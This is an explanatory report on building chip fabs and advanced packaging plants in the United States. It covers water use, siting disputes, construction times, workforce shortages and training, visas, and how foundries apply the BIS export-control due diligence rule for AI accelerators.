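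Companies calculate recycling rates in different ways. If TSMC recovers 90 percent of the wastewater and reuses it in its fabs, the first three fabs will need about 4.8 million gallons of city water a day. If seven more fabs each used as much as the third, all ten would need 65 million gallons a day without recycling and 18 million with it. That is slightly more than the first three would need without recycling.

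In April 2024 the Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, urged the government to make the 90 percent recycling promise a condition of TSMC's funding. Its Arizona director, Sandy Bahr, pointed out that even at this rate, replacing 10 percent of the water each day would amount to a complete new supply three times a month. The Sierra Club was right to ask for a binding commitment, though TSMC's wastewater permit already required the recycling plant to be running by June 2028. A delay could therefore cause permit problems for the fabs.

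### Why Amkor moved its plant

Amkor first chose 56 acres in Vistancia, a planned community in Peoria. According to the City of Peoria, industrial use had been allowed on the land for more than 20 years. The city council approved the development agreement unanimously in February 2024, but many residents did not want the plant near homes and schools. *Amkor Moves $2B Chip Facility to Larger Arizona Site* (Raffetto, 2025) describes months of delay and objections about health and the environment.

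The planned plant had also outgrown the site. The original plan was for 500,000 square feet (46,000 square meters) of floor space, but The Real Deal's *Amkor begins construction on bigger Peoria factory* (2025) puts the new plan at about four times that. According to the City of Peoria's *Amkor Technology at Peoria Innovation Core (PIC)*, Amkor agreed in February 2025 to make another site its first choice because TSMC's expansion meant Amkor needed more space. Opposition and the need for space were both reasons to move, and it is hard to tell which mattered more.

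The new site was state land, which Arizona sells by public auction. Peoria and Amkor kept their plan secret to avoid attracting rival bidders, and the city began clearing and grading the land before the sale. In August 2025 the city, the only bidder, bought 834.5 acres for $46.7 million, according to AZBEX's *Amkor shifts factory site to Peoria Innovation Core*. The council approved a move to 104 of those acres almost immediately, and Amkor began construction in September, about 18 months after the first council vote.

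The city's original agreement with Amkor had also raised a question under the Gift Clause of Arizona's constitution, which restricts public subsidies to private companies. In June 2025 the attorney general's office sent the city a request for an investigation into whether the agreement complied with the clause. The city's lawyer, Berg, replied in July in *Response to Official Letter Request Regarding Gift Clause Compliance* (2025).

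Objections continued after the move. In May 2026 the council agreed to sell Amkor another 67 acres for $32.5 million. Van Wickler's *Amkor expansion prompts calls for transparency* quotes a Vistancia resident, Brian Parks, who supports new jobs but wants to know how much water the plant will use, how it will transport chemicals and what would happen in an accident. These are reasonable questions, and a company can answer most of them before it chooses a site.

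### Is Taiwan faster because of its rules?

Published comparisons of construction times differ widely. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (CSET, 2021) found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 736 days from the start of construction to production in the United States and 654 in Taiwan. Exyte, a German fab builder, gives 38 months for the United States and 19 for Taiwan. VerWey's average includes many older and simpler fabs, so Exyte's figures may be closer to what a builder would face today.

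TSMC's own fabs allow a more direct comparison:

| Fab | Construction began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | About 28 months |
| First fab in Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 months |
| First fab in Phoenix | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 43 months |

The Phoenix fab took about 15 months longer to build than the fab it was modeled on. The gap reflects a mixture of building permits, inspections, the pandemic, a shortage of skilled workers, and the challenge of building the company's first advanced fab in an unfamiliar country. NEPA did not contribute, and neither did zoning, which was finished before construction began.

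In January 2025 Wei blamed permits for much of the delay, saying that every step in Arizona needed one and took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Wei also said that TSMC had spent $35 million helping to draw up 18,000 rules because the local authorities had none for such a plant. The lack of rules should be less of a problem for the next fab.

Building abroad need not add a year, judging by TSMC's Kumamoto fab, although that fab uses older and simpler processes. TSMC now aims to build its Arizona fabs in about two years, according to New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years*. Most of the permits are the same as before, so if TSMC succeeds, much of the original delay must have come from inexperience and staffing. Nobody has published a full breakdown of the causes, but regulation probably accounted for less than half of the 15-month delay.

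Regulation could have delayed later fabs for longer, because a major air permit might have held up construction for a year. EPA's letter removes much of that risk for TSMC. The gap between build times in Taiwan and the United States seems smaller for packaging plants. TSMC started building in Chiayi in May 2024 and began mass production there in 2026, roughly two years later. Amkor is allowing a little under two and a half years in Peoria.

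Taiwan's main advantage is that its government prepares sites in advance. It develops science parks with roads, water and power, and studies the environmental effects of a whole park before companies lease plots in it. Local opposition and safeguards can stop projects in Taiwan too. TSMC dropped plans for a fab in Longtan in 2023 after residents objected to losing their land, and in 2024 it stopped work on part of the Chiayi site when builders found possible archaeological remains.

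The case for faster approval is strongest where a federal review would hold up the whole project. Federal environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, longer than TSMC took to build its first Phoenix fab. Manufacturing Dive reported that chipmakers used the threat of such delays to argue for the 2024 exemption. A one-year delay to a plant that could finish 50,000 accelerators a month would mean 600,000 fewer accelerators.

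One argument for safeguards is the industry's history of pollution. In the early 1980s, California officials found that solvents from chip plants had leaked into groundwater. Santa Clara County, the center of Silicon Valley, still has more than 20 sites on the federal list of the most polluted places. In Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024), Harry Manin of the Sierra Club warned that the exemption could leave communities relying on promises that funding contracts do not always include.

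Cities can save a lot of time without weakening these protections by zoning land early, building utilities in advance and reviewing applications in parallel. Other changes take information away from the public and may save little time. For example, Maricopa County used to publish estimates of how much hazardous pollution would reach the air around some large plants. It stopped because it found no clear legal basis for doing so, according to Trinity Consultants. Plants still have to control those pollutants, but residents will find less information in the permit file about the air they will breathe.

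## Finding workers to build and run the plants

TSMC blamed the slow start in Phoenix on permitting and a shortage of skilled workers. A plant needs four groups of workers at different times. Construction workers put up the building, specialists install the machines, technicians keep them running, and engineers adjust the process until nearly all the chips work.

### Four groups of workers

While TSMC was building two fabs in Phoenix, 3,000 union members made up about a quarter of the construction workforce (Taipei Times, 2023), which implies a total of about 12,000. TSMC expects its first three fabs there to employ 6,000 people, an average of 2,000 each. According to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the workforce in American fabs, and technicians and operators hold nearly half of foundry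 jobs.

| Group | Number needed | Training | Typical US pay | US supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction trades | About 12,000 for two fabs | About four years for most apprenticeships | $62,000 | Large, but data centers and other projects want the same people |
| Tool installers | Several hundred at the peak | A trade, plus experience with chipmaking tools | $64,000 | Small, and mostly trained on Intel's fabs |
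| Technicians | About 1,000 per fab | Ten days to two years | $50,000 | Colleges can expand it quickly |
| Process engineers | About 800 per fab | A degree, then one to two years | $100,000 to $120,000 | About 1,500 new engineers a year for the whole industry |

The pay figures are approximate 2024 national medians for the closest occupations in government statistics, such as electricians for the construction trades. Specialists with years of experience in chip plants can earn much more.

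Electricians and pipefitters who have worked in clean rooms are the hardest construction workers to find. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* reports fewer than 35 percent of American apprentices finish their programs. An apprentice who starts now and takes four years will qualify in late 2030, after most of the plants under construction are due to open. Apprentices do useful work before then, but experienced workers have to supervise them.

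Installing a tool is different from ordinary construction. The machine arrives in pieces, and the crew has to level it and connect it to power, vacuum, cooling water and very pure gases. A leak or a little dirt in a gas line can spoil wafers for weeks before anyone finds the cause. The toolmaker's engineers usually do the final adjustments, and they travel from one new plant to the next, so American projects that open at the same time will compete for them.

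TSMC's Phoenix campus will need far more people if the company builds everything it has pledged. Evertiq reports a forecast of more than 40,000 construction jobs and 18,000 on-site employees for the full project. Pearl Chang Esau, a workforce consultant for TSMC, estimated 25,000 jobs over roughly the next decade, half of them for locally hired technicians (Yu 2026, *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms*).

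### What the shortage forecasts assume

Most estimates of the worker shortage come from three forecasts. The consulting firm Oxford Economics prepared the first, *Chipping Away* (2023), for the Semiconductor Industry Association. McKinsey published the second in 2024. The third is a 2026 analysis by McKinsey and the SEMI Foundation, SEMI's training arm. Quinn summarizes it in *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*.

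| Forecast | Period | Workers needed | Expected shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 2023–2030 | 238,000, including replacements | 67,000 |
| McKinsey | 2024–2029 | 163,000 | 59,000 to 146,000 |
| McKinsey and SEMI Foundation | 2026–2030 | 189,000 | 127,000 to 157,000 |

For the Semiconductor Industry Association's forecast, Oxford Economics compared graduates in relevant subjects with job openings across the whole economy and found 20 percent too few technicians and 39 percent too few engineers and computer scientists. It then applied those percentages to the openings it expected in the chip industry. The association says that 58 percent of the industry's new jobs could go unfilled, but that figure divides the shortage across all technical openings by the number of new jobs alone. The shortage is 28 percent of all technical openings, including those for the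 153,000 people the industry must hire as replacements.

The method also assumes that each job goes to one graduate with a relevant qualification, which is reasonable for engineers but not for technicians. Karsten and Koslosky report that 82 percent of technician and operator jobs at foundries required no more than a high school diploma in 2022, so the pool of candidates is much larger than the number of graduates.

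McKinsey's *Closing the Semiconductor Talent Gap* (2024) estimates how many people it would take to run the fab capacity that companies had announced. It assumes that 52 percent of engineering graduates take engineering jobs and that 3 percent of those go into the chip industry, which gives 1,500 new engineers a year. Adding 1,000 technicians a year brings the total to 15,000 people over six years, so few that the upper estimate of the shortage is nearly as large as the total need. The lower estimate assumes that training programs supported by the CHIPS Act meet all their targets.

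The 3 percent could rise if chip companies paid more or recruited earlier. But even if that share tripled, the country would gain only 27,000 chip engineers in six years, compared with the 88,000 McKinsey thought it would need. The rest would have to come from other industries or other countries.

The 2026 forecast has a similar structure. It projects 62,000 new workers, which leaves a shortage of 127,000. About 31,000 of the new workers come from CHIPS-funded programs. Without them the shortage would be about 158,000, so the upper estimate of 157,000 seems to assume that those programs produce almost nobody. SEMI (2026) gives the full range, while news reports tend to quote only "as many as 157,000". The Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* (2026) adds the important condition that the shortage will appear if the country keeps training people at its current rate.

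Demand for workers since 2023 has been weaker than the first two forecasts suggested. McKinsey expected the yearly need for additional engineers to rise from 9,000 in 2024 to 17,000 in 2025. Instead, Intel postponed its Ohio fabs and in July 2025 cut about 2,400 jobs in Oregon and 700 in Arizona. Karsten and Koslosky searched for manufacturing jobs at American chipmakers and found 3,441 postings between January 2023 and April 2025. Their search was narrow, and one posting can cover several jobs, but so few postings would be surprising if the industry urgently needed tens of thousands of people.

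The shortage may be arriving late because the fabs are late. The 2026 analysis projects that demand for workers will accelerate after 2027, when several plants will be increasing production at the same time. Its forecast of a shortage seems most credible for engineers. In its survey, 73 percent of employers had significant difficulty hiring engineers, compared with 48 percent for technicians. For Arizona, it projects a shortage of 5,900 engineers and 4,200 technicians through 2030.

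### Why packaging is harder to staff

None of these forecasts is much help to a packaging plant. Karsten and Koslosky leave packaging out. The Semiconductor Industry Association's scope notes contradict each other. One excludes packaging, while another includes packaging jobs that share a job code with fab work. Forecasts based on wafer capacity can easily miss a plant that makes no processor wafers.

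Packaging plants need many workers. When Amkor broke ground in Peoria, it expected to employ up to 3,000 people, more than TSMC expects to employ at any one of its first three fabs. Few Americans have done packaging work since the industry moved to Asia. Intel's plant in New Mexico employs many of those who have, and to hire them, Amkor would have to persuade them to leave.

Some fab skills carry over to advanced packaging. A technician who has run etching, plating or polishing tools could make interposers with little retraining, and a maintenance technician can learn a new machine. It is harder to find an engineer who knows why a large package bends as it cools, or which change to the resin will stop the bending without causing bubbles. People learn this by working on a line with thousands of failed packages to examine, and the United States has hardly any such lines.

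A shortage of experienced engineers could therefore cost far more than their salaries. Suppose a plant makes 50,000 good accelerators a month, and a weak engineering team takes six months longer to raise its yield from 90 to 98 percent. At the B200's costs, the plant would spend about $340 more on dies and memory for each good package, or about $100 million over the six months. A hundred experienced engineers at $300,000 a year each, including relocation, would cost $15 million over the same period.

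Automated plants need fewer operators and more technicians. Older packaging lines employed many operators to carry parts and load machines. In a modern plant, robots and overhead rails can move the wafers, but technicians have to maintain the robots. In the 2026 survey, 77 percent of respondents named automation and AI among the changes most likely to affect their staffing. AI can already help engineers trace a fall in yield to a particular machine, which should let a small team of experts support more lines, but people still have to repair the machines.

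### The dispute at TSMC Arizona

When TSMC announced the delay to its first Phoenix fab in July 2023, its then chairman, Mark Liu, said there was "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" with the necessary expertise and that TSMC might fly in people from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023). TSMC was installing equipment by then, so it was mainly short of specialists rather than general builders.

The Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, a group of unions, objected angrily. Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers* describes a column in which the council's president, Aaron Butler, wrote that Arizona workers had built fabs for Intel for 40 years and that the unions had supplied every hour of labor TSMC requested. Butler accused TSMC of using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers. The council also alleged that hundreds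 of less skilled Taiwanese workers would replace its members, according to 12News. Unions asked members of Congress to block about 500 visas.

TSMC's and the unions' accounts could both be partly true. Arizona had plenty of people with fab experience, but they had learned on Intel's buildings and tools, and TSMC wanted to copy its plant in Tainan. The unions could have had enough workers for every job TSMC's contractors advertised, but nobody who had installed that particular set of machines. Neither side published records showing which tasks ran late and who was doing them, and TSMC had a reason to blame the labor market for any mistakes of its own.

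They settled in December 2023. GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), from the Phoenix area's economic development council, sets out the terms:

- TSMC would help the unions develop training programs.
- It would share its safety assessments, audits and incident records with them.
- It would focus on hiring locally, but it and its suppliers could employ foreign workers with specialized experience.
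- A joint committee would meet every quarter, and once a year it would forecast how many workers the project needed.

The unions wanted a written agreement before the Commerce Department began paying out CHIPS Act money, according to Bloomberg (2023). They would have had less leverage afterward. But the joint statement didn't limit the number of foreign workers, so TSMC kept the freedom it had wanted most. The yearly forecast may be the most useful term for other projects to copy, since telling a union a year ahead how many pipefitters a plant needs gives it time to recruit them.

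The shortage continued after the agreement. When TSMC postponed its second fab in January 2024, Liu again cited a lack of skilled workers, along with uncertainty over federal funding, according to an update to a Construction Dive (2023) article.

A second conflict developed among the people who would run the fab. By the summer of 2024, about half of TSMC's 2,200 employees in Phoenix had come from Taiwan. American engineers told the news site Rest of World that they worked very long days and struggled to follow meetings and documents in Mandarin. Some of their Taiwanese colleagues thought the Americans lacked the dedication that had made TSMC successful. TSMC says the transferred staff bring knowledge nobody in Arizona had, and Chang Esau told Yu that they are there to train Americans.

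In August 2024 Deborah Howington, who worked in recruitment for TSMC in the United States, sued the company in federal court in California. She alleges that TSMC favored Taiwanese and Chinese workers in hiring and promotion, partly by asking for Mandarin in jobs that did not need it. More than a dozen other current and former employees had joined the suit by the end of the year. TSMC says that it hires and promotes people without regard to race or nationality. As of late 2025, the court had not decided whether the allegations were true. The case is difficult because most people who have run TSMC's process are Taiwanese, and an employer can legally prefer workers with that experience but not workers of a particular nationality.

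In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that early yields at the Phoenix fab were about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This is good evidence against the idea that chips made in America must be worse. It is weaker evidence about American workers alone, because many experienced Taiwanese staff helped to achieve those yields.

### Visas for engineers and installers

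Non-citizens held 22 percent of engineering and software jobs in the American chip industry in 2022, according to an estimate that Karsten and Koslosky cite. A company that wants to bring people from Taiwan or South Korea has four main routes:

| Visa | Whom it suits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| B-1, business visitor | Specialists who install or repair equipment bought from a foreign company, or teach Americans to do so | Short stays, with no ordinary construction work |
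| E-2, treaty investor | Managers and essential specialists at a company owned mainly by people from their own country | Only for countries with a suitable treaty, which include Taiwan and South Korea |
| L-1, transfer within a company | Managers and specialists who have worked for the company abroad for at least one of the past three years | Five years for specialists, seven for managers |
| H-1B, specialized occupation | Engineers with degrees, including foreign graduates of US universities | 85,000 new visas a year for most employers, allotted by lottery |

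The L-1 visa suits TSMC and Amkor best because it has no yearly limit and both companies already employ packaging engineers in Asia. A startup with no foreign office cannot use it.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers who are outside the United States. The proclamation was to last a year unless Trump extended it, so the fee may have lapsed by the time an employer files. Officials later said that it did not apply to people changing status within the country, such as students who had just graduated. Since February 2026 the H-1B lottery has also favored higher-paid jobs, which helps companies hiring senior engineers and hurts those hiring recent graduates.

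For a packaging plant, even the full fee could be worth paying. Fifty engineers would cost $5 million, far less than $100 million in scrapped parts. The fee is a greater obstacle for small suppliers and for universities that need instructors.

Foreign students already in the country may be an easier source of engineers. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that about 16,000 foreign engineers with American master's degrees or doctorates leave the country each year, either by choice or because of immigration rules. If a tenth of them stayed and took chip jobs, the number of engineers joining the industry each year would roughly double from the current 1,500. Industry participants at a CSET discussion in May 2025 worried more about losing people with advanced degrees than about finding technicians.

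Immigration enforcement has also become a risk for construction schedules. In September 2025 agents detained about 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many of the Koreans had come to install equipment. The two governments then set up a working group, and the United States confirmed that Korean specialists could install, service and repair equipment on B-1 visas or under the visa waiver program. That gives SK Hynix some assurance for its Indiana plant, as long as its contractors don't use those visitors for construction work.

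Reuters reported in November 2025 that the United States and Taiwan were discussing a deal in which Taiwanese companies would train American workers as well as invest. A useful commitment would specify how many experienced engineers would come, how long they would stay, and how many Americans each would train. Besides visas, a company may need an export license before it shares controlled technology with some foreign employees.

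### Comparing the training programs

Arizona has tried almost every kind of technician training. The shortest is the Quick Start course at the Maricopa community colleges, which provides 40 hours of instruction over ten days. In its first year, 684 people enrolled, 589 (86 percent) earned certificates, and the waiting list grew to more than 3,000. But Karsten and Koslosky found that a sizable share of surveyed graduates were still looking for work, because employers had slowed their hiring and told the colleges little about when it would pick up.

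Rio Salado College in Tempe opened a free 12-week course in the fall of 2026, after consulting TSMC and Intel. Students start with virtual-reality headsets, then spend about 20 hours in a university clean room. The course leads to interviews with chipmakers. It is too small and too new to judge, with only about a dozen students in the first public class.

In an apprenticeship, the company hires people before training them, so they don't finish their training without a job. TSMC has apprenticeships for equipment, process, facilities and manufacturing technicians, and Intel has a one-year program for facilities technicians.

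| Program | Length | Best available result |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Start | 10 days | 86 percent earned a certificate, but many later struggled to find work |
| Rio Salado course | 12 weeks | None yet |
| US apprenticeships in general | Usually four years | Fewer than 35 percent finish |
| Short courses and apprenticeships tied to an employer's hiring | Varies | 70 to 90 percent find jobs |
| TSMC's training in Taiwan | 12 to 18 months | High early yields in Phoenix, though transferred staff contributed too |

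These results measure different things, so the 86 percent does not show that Quick Start is better than an apprenticeship. Almost anyone can finish a ten-day course, while someone who leaves an apprenticeship after two years may already be a good technician. The 2026 analysis's figure of 70 to 90 percent is the most useful to a college because it applies when courses follow an employer's hiring schedule. Quick Start's graduates had trouble when its courses no longer matched that schedule.

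Training in Taiwan is the most expensive option and probably the best one for process engineers. TSMC sent about 600 of its first American engineers to Tainan, where they could learn on a working copy of the fab they would later run. Amkor could do the same at its packaging plants in South Korea. But a year abroad is hard for engineers with families, and competitors can easily hire away engineers who return with rare skills.

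Federal funding for training is small compared with funding for plants. In May SEMI announced four regional training networks that could each receive up to $20 million over five years. The maximum total of $80 million comes to about $420 for each of the 189,000 workers in the 2026 forecast. Colleges also struggle to buy chipmaking tools, which soon become obsolete, and to keep instructors who could earn far more in a fab.

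### How many trainees one plant needs

A planner can estimate the number of people who must start training each year with a simple formula:

trainees = (new jobs + average staff × turnover) ÷ (completion rate × share of graduates who take a job at the plant)

Suppose a packaging plant needs 1,000 technicians and hires them evenly over two years. The Semiconductor Industry Association uses a yearly replacement rate of 11 percent for technicians. If 86 percent of trainees finish, as in Quick Start, and 70 percent of those take a job at the plant (an assumed figure), about 60 of every 100 trainees become technicians there.

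| | First year | Second year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Replacements | 28 | 83 | 110 |
| Trainees who must start | 877 | 968 | 183 |

The plant needs about five times as many trainees while it is hiring its initial workforce as it does afterward. A college that expands for the opening will have empty classrooms two years later unless another plant opens nearby, so neighboring companies have good reason to coordinate their hiring.

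The 11 percent turnover rate is probably too low for a single plant, because it counts people who leave the occupation but not those who take the same job at a competitor. With TSMC, Intel and Amkor all hiring around Phoenix, turnover could plausibly reach 20 percent. The plant would then need 332 new trainees in each later year instead of 183. If it raised pay or improved shifts enough to keep turnover at 11 percent, it would not need the additional 149.

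Quick Start enrolled 684 people in its first year, too few for this one plant, but it had a waiting list of 3,000, which would have been enough. Companies in Phoenix can therefore probably find the technicians they need if they tell the colleges early enough when they will hire.

Engineers are harder to find. If the plant also needs 800 engineers over the same two years and 6 percent leave each year, it must hire 412 in the first year, more than a quarter of the 1,500 who join the American industry annually. New hires without chip experience need one to two years of training, so a plant that opens in early 2028 should have hired them between early 2026 and early 2027.

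## Applying export controls at the fab and the packaging plant

A plant may need the US government's permission to ship what it makes. For an accelerator, that depends largely on how powerful the finished product is, which the company making the silicon may have no way to tell. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has therefore given foundries and packaging companies a procedure based on things they can check, such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors.

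### Why a foundry may not know what it is making

Each company in the production chain sees a different part of the product:

| Fact | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Process, die size, roughly how many transistors the die holds | Foundry |
| How many dies share the package, and whether HBM sits beside them | Packaging company |
| Computing performance of the finished product | Designer |
| Who will use it | Seller, and sometimes only the last buyer |

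When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, it explained why a foundry may not be able to tell how powerful a chip will be. A customer can describe its chip as weaker than it is. The contract may forbid the foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file even when the foundry can study it. If another company does the packaging, the foundry does not see the finished product that contains its dies.

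BIS had already told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, but foundries had no guidance for chips just under 50 billion. The new rule relies on the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can confirm between them.

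### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The best-known failure came to light in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a processor die made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

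CSIS later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. That would be a major production run, requiring more than 30,000 wafers at about 60 large dies per wafer, even if every die worked. TSMC seems to have believed it was serving an ordinary customer.

In the January 2025 rule, BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical" and described persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. The rule does not name Huawei. That same month, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods.

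The new rule would probably have stopped the order. At an assumed 90 million transistors per square millimeter, a 7 nm die of 600 square millimeters counts as 54 billion transistors. That is well above the limit of 30 billion, and TSMC could not have cleared the chip by relying on the customer's statement of its performance.

### What 3A090.a covers

3A090.a is the entry in the US control list for the most powerful AI chips. It measures them by total processing performance (TPP):

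TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, and bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiplication and addition as two operations. A buyer can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800.

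A chip falls under 3A090.a if it meets either of these conditions:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more
- its TPP is 1,600 or more, and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic dies in square millimeters) is 5.92 or more

NVIDIA's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, seven and a half times the first threshold. It has about 1,600 square millimeters of processor silicon, so its performance density is about 22.5.

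The second condition covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts many processors for cars, phones and games. Some less powerful data center chips fall under a neighboring entry, 3A090.b.

### The procedure, step by step

Under the foundry due diligence rule, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume, unless it can show otherwise, that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the ways of showing this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19.

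The new rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", as an executive order requires. An "advanced SI semiconductor" means an advanced AI chip.

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Groups D:1 and D:4 add others that raise security or missile concerns, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The November rule adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The commerce secretary can name more countries. Below, "the listed countries" means all of these and Macau.

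A foundry or OSAT can work through an order in this sequence:

1. **Check the process.** If the chip is a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors that rise above the silicon surface, the presumption applies. Nearly every new processor for phones, computers or data centers meets this test.
2. **Check the designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized", its datasheet or written statement of the chip's TPP and performance density settles the matter.
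3. **Check where the designer is.** If the designer does not qualify under step 2, and it or its ultimate parent company is in a listed country, the chip stays under 3A090.a. Before November 19, the plant could have gone on to step 4.
4. **Check who packages the chip.** The foundry may do it, anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, or an OSAT on BIS's approved list may. If neither does, the presumption stands.
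5. **Count the transistors.** If the finished package is under the limit for that year, the foundry or approved OSAT can attest to this, and the chip is clear of the presumption.
6. **Look up the license rules.** The plant must treat any chip it has not cleared as a 3A090.a chip, and check its destination and everyone involved in the sale.

ETNews (2026), reporting on the November amendment, says step 3 leaves companies in these countries only the designer route. The rule also depends on the parent company, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by opening a design office in Germany.

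The transistor limits depend on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Year of export | Limit without HBM | Limit with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 35 billion | 30 billion |
| 2028 | Unclear: 30 or 35 billion | 30 billion |
| 2029 and later | 40 billion | 30 billion |

The rule sets a higher limit for exports "completed in 2027" and another for 2029 onward, but does not mention 2028. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last two years. Read literally, though, the rule returns the limit to 30 billion for 2028, so a company planning a chip for that year should ask BIS or stay under 30 billion.

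The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in the package. A company can estimate it quickly by multiplying each die's area by the highest transistor density its process allows, then adding the results. This usually overestimates the count, because no real chip is packed that tightly everywhere. If the result is over the limit, the company can use design software to estimate the actual number from the layout file.

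The 30-billion-transistor limit becomes stricter as processes improve. At 140 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of a 5 nm process, a die reaches the limit at 214 square millimeters. At 220 million, which is closer to 3 nm, it does so at 136 square millimeters. The planned increases to 35 and 40 billion partly offset this, but only for chips without HBM.

### Who is on the approved lists

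The January 2025 rule listed 33 approved designers, including every large American accelerator company (NVIDIA, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and others) and a few unexpected companies, such as Boeing. It also listed 24 approved OSATs, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Amkor and ASE, so the companies planning to package accelerators in the United States already qualify.

A new packaging company would have to apply to BIS, which asks who owns it, which advanced chips it expects to handle and how it keeps records. The company must also agree to let US officials inspect its plants. A committee from several agencies then decides. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau cannot join either list.

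A startup that wants to package chips for small designers should apply for approval well before its plant opens, because its transistor counts have no effect under the rule until it is approved. Applying carries little risk, since a refusal creates no new license requirement.

### Three orders

The three orders below are examples, and the two car chips are invented. Each car chip has a 120-square-millimeter die made on a 5 nm process, which counts as 120 × 140 million = 16.8 billion transistors.

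| | NVIDIA's B200 | Car chip, designer in Munich | Car chip, designer in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's status | Approved | Authorized | Neither |
| Transistors | 208 billion | 16.8 billion | 16.8 billion |
| HBM | Eight stacks | None | None |
| Packaging | TSMC | Amkor | Amkor |
| TPP | 36,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Result | Under 3A090.a | Cleared | Treated as under 3A090.a |

The B200 passes step 2 because NVIDIA is an approved designer, so TSMC can rely on its figures. But those figures put the chip far above the threshold, and the routes in the procedure help only chips that are weaker than they might appear. Accelerators remain controlled whoever designs them, so the foundry moves on to the license rules.

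The Munich company has two ways to clear its chip. It can state the chip's TPP itself while it is still authorized, or Amkor can attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. If a later model put two of these dies in one package, it would contain 33.6 billion transistors. Amkor could not clear that product until January 2027, when the limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion.

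The Singapore company's chip is identical, and until November 18 Amkor could have cleared it the same way. Now either the designer must get approved or the foundry needs a license to send the chips to Singapore, even though the chips' TPP is a sixth of the main threshold.

### What happened to authorized designers

BIS created authorized status as a temporary arrangement for designers it had not yet vetted. It covers companies headquartered in Taiwan or most US-allied countries, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent is located in Macau or a D:5 country. The companies must also provide information for the foundry to pass on to BIS.

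Authorized IC designer status was due to become much narrower on April 13, 2026. On April 7, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to December 31. This gave companies more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

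As of early December, authorized designers still have their status. After December 31, only those that have applied for approval can keep it, for up to 180 days after they applied. A company that applied on December 31 could keep its status until June 29, 2027.

The wording could put companies that applied early at a disadvantage. The 180 days run from the application date, so they will be over by the end of the year for any company that applied before about July 4, 2026. Taken literally, the rule would end that company's status at the deadline unless BIS had approved it by then, while a competitor that waited until December to apply would be covered for another six months. BIS may not have intended this, and an early applicant should ask about it now. In the meantime, the applicant can arrange for an approved OSAT to package its smaller chips.

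### What foundries report

Foundries report to BIS every three months on the controlled or presumed controlled chips they make for authorized designers. Each report lists the designer, its products and the quantity sold, and includes a questionnaire about the customer. Foundries do not have to report on approved designers.

The questionnaire lists signs that a customer is not what it says it is, such as company records that don't match the customer's description of its business, or an order too large for a company of its size. If any warning sign is present, the foundry must investigate before it goes ahead.

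The next reporting period ends on January 31, 2027. The regulation allows foundries 30 days after that to report, which would be March 2, but BIS's explanation of the rule gives February 28. Foundries should use the earlier date.

TSMC could have carried out these checks in the Huawei case. A foundry about to make tens of thousands of wafers for a customer has the resources to find out who owns that customer and who its other customers are. The reports also let BIS compare information from several foundries, which might expose a pattern that no single foundry could see.

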